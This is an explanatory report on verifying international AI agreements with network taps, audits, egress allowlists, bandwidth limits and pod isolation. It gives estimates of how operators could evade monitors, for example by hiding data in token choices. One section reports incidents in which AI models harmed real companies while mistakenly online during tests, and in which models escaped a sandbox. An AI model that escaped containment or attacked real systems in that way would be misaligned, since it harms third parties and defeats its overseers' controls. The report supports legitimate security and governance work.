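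#### What the design assumes

The gateway is useful only if every link between the cluster and the outside world goes through it. Ensuring this requires physical supervision, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. Guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden cables and radio transmitters. Accidental radio signals from the servers are a minor concern. The fastest leak of this kind that nacicankaya found carried about 1,000 bits a second over three metres in a laboratory. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to leak.

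An active device can also fail and cut off the data centre. At the note's price of $2 per million tokens, a 256-GPU block producing 385,000 tokens a second earns about $67,000 a day, so operators would insist on a backup.

The gateway is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 Mb/s, while their example of 100,000 GPUs would need about 320 Gb/s. Speed shouldn't be the main difficulty, because other researchers have built devices that clean headers at 100 Gb/s, and a mid-range FPGA can calculate hashes at 400 Gb/s with about 13% of its logic. Nobody has tested whether the complete system would withstand a determined attack, and this is the bigger uncertainty.

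### Precedents in financial markets

Stock exchanges already use similar hardware. Traders sometimes try to disguise their activity, so regulators in Europe and the United States require complete records with precise timestamps. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has installed dozens of FPGA-based devices from Arista to capture trading traffic. Such commercial taps work at up to 400 Gb/s, and nacicankaya mentions one that records times to within 100 picoseconds. Military networks are another precedent. Germany has approved an FPGA-based network card made by Infodas for information classified as secret, including by NATO.

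These examples show that taps can record everything on a fast link and that their records can stand up in legal disputes. But a stock exchange picks its own taps and trusts them, and it does not need to hide the contents of the traffic from the people who check the records. An AI inspector's tap, by contrast, has to satisfy both the inspector and the operator.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. If the answers are sent one after the other, the first hash covers the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash. The operator therefore needs an index that lists which prompts and answers correspond to each hash.

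In Cankaya's draft, the audit takes place in an isolated environment inside the operator's building, so the data never leave. The inspector and the operator each provide a computer there. Both computers reassemble the data, check them against the hash, run the model on the same prompt and compare the answers. They can then assess whether the use was allowed. A verdict leaves the environment only if both computers agree, and it normally reveals only which hashes they checked.

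The inspector needs to check surprisingly few records. If a fraction *p* of them is false, one random challenge misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* challenges all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 challenges give

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

The total number of records doesn't matter, so 3,200 challenges are as effective for a trillion records as for a million. The inspector would need about 32,000 challenges to find a violation one-tenth the size with the same probability.

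The 96% assumes that every false record fails when challenged. If the check exposes only half of them, the probability falls to 80%. If technical faults also made one in a thousand accurate records fail, 3,200 challenges would produce about three false accusations.

Cankaya treats a missing original, or one that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure by the operator. If the model gives a different answer when rerun, or the two computers produce different results, the cause could be a lie or a fault, and both sides have to investigate. They would need to agree on the procedure in advance, because otherwise a cheater could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, or an innocent bug could end the agreement.

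Random challenges also can't find secret work whose results stay in the building, because that work leaves no record at the edge. Cankaya and colleagues expect that enough successful audits would show that the declared work had used all the hardware's capacity. This requires a reliable estimate of how fast the hardware should have run, and an operator has an incentive to make its declared work look slower than it is.

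### When the same calculation gives a different result

Rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce its answer exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each step rounds down. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds up to 101. On a GPU, the order can depend on which part of a calculation finishes first, the type of chip, and how many requests the server has grouped together.

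Usually only the last bits differ. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. An inspector who rejected every such difference would accuse honest operators, so the check has to tolerate small deviations. A dishonest operator could use this tolerance to hide information in the answers, which the gateway can't rewrite the way it does headers.

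Based on experiments with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape in this way. For 200,000 GPUs at full load, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to remove a terabyte of model weights in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer. For hidden text rather than weights, a token takes 16 to 32 bits, so the operator could smuggle out one secret token for every 160 to 320 declared ones.

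In the research note of April 2026, nacicankaya was far more optimistic, estimating that a well-controlled edge would leak only about 100 bits a second from 100,000 GPUs, but stressed that this was a rough guess. The estimates probably differ because nacicankaya assumes that an inspector can work out exactly what the answers should have been. If so, the gateway's security depends less on its own hardware than on whether reruns can reproduce those answers exactly.

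There has been progress toward exact reruns. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles and a remedy for each. For example, the operator can record the random numbers used to choose tokens, and the inspector can rerun a whole batch instead of one prompt. Using whole numbers instead of decimals avoids the rounding problem in addition. Google described the infrastructure used to train its first Gemini models as fully deterministic. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that DeepSeek released in April 2026, which gives identical results regardless of the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed.

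An exact rerun generally requires the same type of chip, which may come from a manufacturer the inspector doesn't trust. The inspector could instead simulate the chip on trusted hardware, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times. That might be acceptable for a few small checks.

### Sampling the traffic between accelerators

Taps between accelerators could catch secret work that produces no traffic at the edge. Recording all the traffic between accelerators is impossible, so nacicankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre between blocks of servers. Each splitter sends a copy of the signal to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA. The operator can't predict which fibre will come next, so any transfer might be sampled.

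In the note's example, the sampler records 0.01% of a block's 204.8 Tb/s, or about 20 Gb/s. If the links were full, this would produce 221 terabytes a day for each block of 256 GPUs. A secret job responsible for 1% of the traffic would contribute about 2 terabytes a day, so the sampler should easily capture some of it, though recognising it is difficult.

A single gradient depends on the model's weights and on the training examples in that step, and part of a KV cache can depend on tens of thousands of tokens. This makes the captured numbers almost as distinctive as a fingerprint, but an inspector has to know what to compare them with. nacicankaya suggests requiring the operator to label each transfer with the job, the type of data, the layer and the training step. The inspector can check these labels against a rerun of the declared job, which should produce the same numbers at the same point.

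Hashes don't work well for traffic between accelerators. The operator can store the original data at the edge and produce them on demand, but there is far too much traffic between accelerators to store. The operator would have to recreate it by rerunning the job, and one different bit would change the hash completely. The taps could instead keep the sampled numbers themselves, and the inspector's software could accept small differences between those numbers and the rerun. But the numbers may reveal trade secrets, so they would have to remain in the building under the operator's supervision. If the operator encrypts the links, it also has to supply the keys.

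### What the 2025 reports expected of taps

Three long reports from 2025 examine how states could verify agreements on AI. The gateway builds on ideas from all three. One of these ideas is the "digital perimeters" that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes for committing an operator to a record of its cluster's traffic.

Baker and colleagues treat taps as one of six independent layers of verification. The others are security features in the chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They value taps because a tap can be added to existing hardware and can be designed for simplicity and security, whereas an AI chip also has to be fast.

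Taps further from the chips miss much of the traffic, and Baker and colleagues think these might mainly support the rerunning of declared work rather than provide a guarantee on their own. Close coverage could require a tap for every accelerator, which means millions of devices. They also say that using sampled traffic to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program is an "unsolved problem". Some undeclared use would probably go unnoticed, and this becomes more dangerous as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. They therefore consider taps and sensors best suited to the early years of an agreement.

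*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, considers simpler checks that don't involve rerunning anything. An operator might declare that data flow only from one group of chips to another, as they do when a model serves users, and network equipment could enforce this. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment would probably have to be custom-made, and they are unsure how easily an operator could fool it. Within a year, traffic patterns inside a server could help classify its work, but both training and serving split models across chips, so the patterns may be too similar to tell apart. Scher and Thiergart think that trying to recognise a large training run by its size is unlikely to work, because a state that controls the whole data centre can divide the run into small, innocent-looking jobs.

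Engineers have since started to build parts of these systems. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo Design's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after that request, describes a pilot that the company is building with network taps and recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The pilot compares answers with a method that allows for small numerical differences. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team decides how to attack the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

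Neither project has yet shown that a complete system works against a hostile operator. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for taps that hash packets, summarises Amodo Design's own assessment of the 17 engineering projects that taps and recomputation would need. Four were active, six had not begun, and seven were not on track.

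## Limiting where traffic may go and how much may leave

A network device can prevent some violations that would otherwise be found only in a later audit. It can allow connections only to certain destinations, or limit how much data leaves per second. Enforcing these rules requires only the address and size of each packet, so they normally work on encrypted traffic too.

### Lists of allowed destinations

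Under a "default-deny" policy, the operator lists the destinations a server may contact, and the network drops packets to any other address. If the list is stored in the flow table of a switch or of a DPU in zero-trust mode, an intruder on the host can't add a destination.

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* draws on an analysis of 70 security breaches. It estimates that three measures could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them: default-deny rules for outgoing traffic, hardware-backed logins, and controls on which programs may run. The estimate covers all three together, so the effect of the traffic rules alone is unknown.

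If the list of allowed destinations includes a public service where anyone can store files, an intruder can send stolen data there. Internet services also change their addresses and share them with other services, which makes a list of addresses hard to maintain. Operators can instead let a server contact only a proxy, a separate machine that checks the name of each requested site. The proxy has to be outside the server's control too.

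### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows the risk of relying only on the test machine's configuration to block internet access. Anthropic had asked its Claude models to break into fictional companies' systems in an environment run by the testing company Irregular. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

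In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

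The earliest of these incidents dates from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A destination rule on a DPU or switch would add a layer that still works if someone misconfigures the test machine. Nobody has shown that such a rule would have stopped these incidents. People who misunderstood whether the machines should be online could also have put the wrong rule in the switch, and an allowlist that included PyPI so that models could install software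 might have allowed the upload too. But a separate rule is easy to check before a test by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirming that the connection fails.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow only one outside connection by default, to the interface the test software uses to reach the model. It also asks them to keep the access keys for that interface outside the test environment and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The published guidance doesn't require separate hardware to enforce the restriction.

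Two other cases from the same summer had different causes. In one, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule enforced by an external device is more valuable when a model can break out of the software around it, but the device may also have vulnerabilities.

In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute had given the models internet access on purpose. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that document, the institute ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. The most serious action was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A tester who allows access to the whole internet loses the protection of a destination list and has to monitor the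 model's actions instead.

A bandwidth limit would have made little difference in any of the three incidents Anthropic first reported, because a few hundred database rows or a small software package can pass in seconds even over a very slow connection. Rate limits are useful for protecting large files, such as the weights of a frontier model, which are among the largest files an AI company has.

### How a rate limiter works

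The usual method is the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permissions to send bytes, not a language model's tokens, so they are called credits in the steps below.

1. The bucket gains *r* credits a second, up to a maximum of *B*. One credit allows one byte.
2. When a packet arrives, the device adds the credits earned since the previous packet.
3. If there are enough credits for the packet's length, the device sends it and subtracts that number.
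4. If there aren't, it holds the packet until there are, or drops it.

In any period of *T* seconds, the device can therefore send at most

*B* + *r* × *T* bytes.

Suppose *r* is 125 kilobytes a second, which is 1 Mb/s, and *B* is 10 MB. After 80 idle seconds the bucket is full, and the server can send 10 MB at once. Over a day it can send about 10.8 GB, and the initial burst adds only 0.1% to that total. The method suits fast network hardware because the device needs to store only two numbers for each limit, the current credits and the time of the last update.

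Like the destination list, the limiter must be outside the host, because anyone who can change *r* can remove the limit. Each device also has its own bucket, so an intruder who controls ten servers with a limit of 1 Mb/s each can send 10 Mb/s. The operator can prevent this with another limit at a shared exit. Because a full bucket keeps no record of last week's traffic, an intruder can also stay just below the limit indefinitely. A separate counter that adds up the bytes over days or weeks would help detect this.

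### How long it takes to steal a model

One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 Gb/s, sending it takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours.

Sending out 1 terabyte of data takes about two hours at 1 Gb/s and about 93 days at 1 Mb/s. A security team is much more likely to discover an intruder in three months than in two hours.

The thief may not need to send the full terabyte. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that the weights can probably be compressed to about one bit per parameter if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. If the original weights take 16 bits each, sending the compressed version would take less than six days instead of 93.

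Answers to users leave by the same route as stolen data would, so the limit has to be high enough to let them through. The table uses the earlier estimate of 250 bytes per token for a small service and Cankaya and colleagues' example of 200 bytes for a very large one. It shows how long a thief would take to remove a terabyte using the whole allowance, which would block users' traffic and attract attention, and using only 1% of it.

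| Limit high enough for | Rate | Thief uses all of it | Thief uses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU server | 30 Mb/s | 3.1 days | 10 months |
| 256 GPUs | 0.77 Gb/s | 2.9 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 GPUs | 320 Gb/s | 25 seconds | 42 minutes |

A large service is harder to protect because its traffic grows with the number of users while the weights stay the same size. For a service with 320 Gb/s of traffic, stealing the weights over 93 days would add only one part in 320,000, which normal variation would hide.

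Separate limits for each server help against an intruder who controls only one of them, but an intruder who controls a hundred can send a different piece of the file from each.

The operator can also reduce the bandwidth that legitimate traffic needs. If the servers sent bare tokens of two to four bytes through the limiter, and a machine without access to the weights wrapped them in messages on the other side, the large service would need only 3.2 to 6.4 Gb/s. A thief using the whole allowance would then need 21 to 42 minutes instead of 25 seconds, which is still far short of 93 days.

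Some legitimate transfers are as large as a theft of model weights would be. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so new weights presumably have to reach those clouds. Any exception for such transfers needs its own protection, such as approval by a second person and a fixed destination.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about its limits

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other security measures. Anthropic aims to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had compromised much of its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed. Unusual bandwidth use can also trigger a block. Anthropic reports that it benefited from having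 to find out, before it could set any limit, which data were leaving its systems and why.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the limits as "network-level restrictions" that make attempts to remove "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. At 1 Mb/s, removing three terabytes would take about nine months. The limits were still among ten security controls in the company's August risk report but, as ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without revealing which. The company also said in August that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which restricts where traffic can go as well as how fast it can leave.

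None of these statements gives the limit or identifies the device that enforces it. "Network-level" suggests enforcement outside the individual server, but this could be done by a physical switch, a DPU or a cloud provider's software. We therefore don't know whether Anthropic's limits would still work if an intruder controlled the hosts. The company doesn't claim that its protections would stop state programmes that specifically target it, or insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights.

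The strictest limit is an air gap, with no connection to other networks. Anthropic named this in 2025 as a possible later step. In May 2026, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly without the physical security a real air gap needs, to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It also planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". A model that serves the public can't be cut off completely, so these environments presumably keep a narrow path for prompts and answers.

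An intruder could try to disguise stolen weights as answers on that path. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could make this harder. The check would still have to tolerate small numerical differences between runs, as an outside inspector must when rerunning a model.

### Keeping groups of chips from training together

A bandwidth limit can also restrict what accelerators do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a pod would communicate at full speed, but the pod's connection to the outside would be so slow that the pod could exchange text but not take part in a large training run. Inspectors would verify the cabling and the special network equipment with visits and cameras, without seeing the operator's code, weights or data.

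The idea works because gradients are far larger than text. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes each. To send them once takes under three seconds at 400 Gb/s, but at 1 Gb/s it takes

140 × 8 / 1 = 1,120 seconds ≈ 19 minutes.

If each training step takes about six seconds of computing, a 19-minute wait after every step makes the run some 180 times slower.

Scher and Thiergart work through a larger example, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Each pod of 128 H100 GPUs would have to send about 812 GB every 6.2 seconds. To serve the same model, a pod would need to receive at most about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits each.

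| Use of a 128-chip pod | Bandwidth in one direction |
|---|---|
| Serving text | 85 kilobytes a second |
| Proposed limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 kilobytes a second |
| Training with rare, compressed updates | 13.1 megabytes a second |
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes a second |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving, but because of the third row, the limit has to be close to the amount serving needs.

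#### Training that communicates less

Pods can train a model together without exchanging gradients after every step. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their changes. In the evidence Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well as with ordinary training when its copies synchronised every 500 steps. With 1.1 billion parameters, performance was slightly worse than with ordinary training at 125 steps and worse again at 500. In a separate study, compression made each update 117 times smaller without harming the result, though this was for fine-tuning an existing model.

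Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could combine both methods, making each update 100 times smaller and sending updates 100 times less often. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a pod would then send 1.4 GB every 100 steps, which takes 11 seconds at 1 Gb/s. The pod would compute for 620 seconds between updates, so a 1 Gb/s limit would hardly slow the run.

At 1 Mb/s, the same update takes about three hours, so the run would be 18 times slower. Training the 405-billion-parameter model in the example would be about 100 times slower, which was the target. So a limit that stops the largest models is weaker against smaller ones. If the smaller model could synchronise every 500 steps without losing quality, its training would be less than four times slower, and a determined government might accept that.

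The 10,000-fold saving is a rough guess, since nobody in the cited studies had achieved it on a large model. But those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have had time to improve the methods since. Scher and Thiergart argue that further progress is unlikely to close the gap between gradients and text, although the limits may have to change. Text can also be compressed, probably to less than one bit per token, which would allow a lower limit. They concede that low-communication training could also be a major problem for other ways of controlling AI computing.

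Faster serving requires a higher limit. At the rate DeepSeek reports for its service, 128 GPUs produce about 237,000 tokens a second. Even if each token is sent as only a 17-bit number, the output needs 4 Mb/s, four times the proposed limit. At the peak rate SemiAnalysis measured on newer chips, the output would need about 35 Mb/s. A limit that high would slow the low-communication run in the Llama example only threefold, although newer chips would also finish their training steps sooner, so the same limit would slow them more.

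An operator could also split the model instead of copying it, so that each pod holds a few layers and passes activations to the next. This needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model designed for this purpose could process 12.5 tokens a second over a 1 Mb/s connection, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with about 2.6 million tokens a second in Llama's training.

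#### What the limit would cost

At 1 Mb/s, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A pod could then send a full set of gradients in about 16 seconds, but almost 28,000 training steps would pass between transfers, far more than the 500 in the studies above.

The limit would also rule out some current ways of serving models. If prefill and decode ran in different pods, sending the 23.5 GB KV cache from the *Lynx* example would take 52 hours, so both stages would have to share a pod. Services that generate images or video might need separate pods under closer supervision.

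Inspectors would have to check that the slow connection is the only one. A hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The operator could still remove the restriction quickly by replacing the network equipment, which helps if the rules are relaxed but also makes the agreement easy to abandon.

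Changes in how companies train models may be a more lasting problem. If most of the computing goes into generating text for the model to learn from, the pods can do that work under the limit and send the text to a smaller group of chips that updates the weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the better ones, already works partly this way. The network equipment cannot distinguish those answers from answers to customers.
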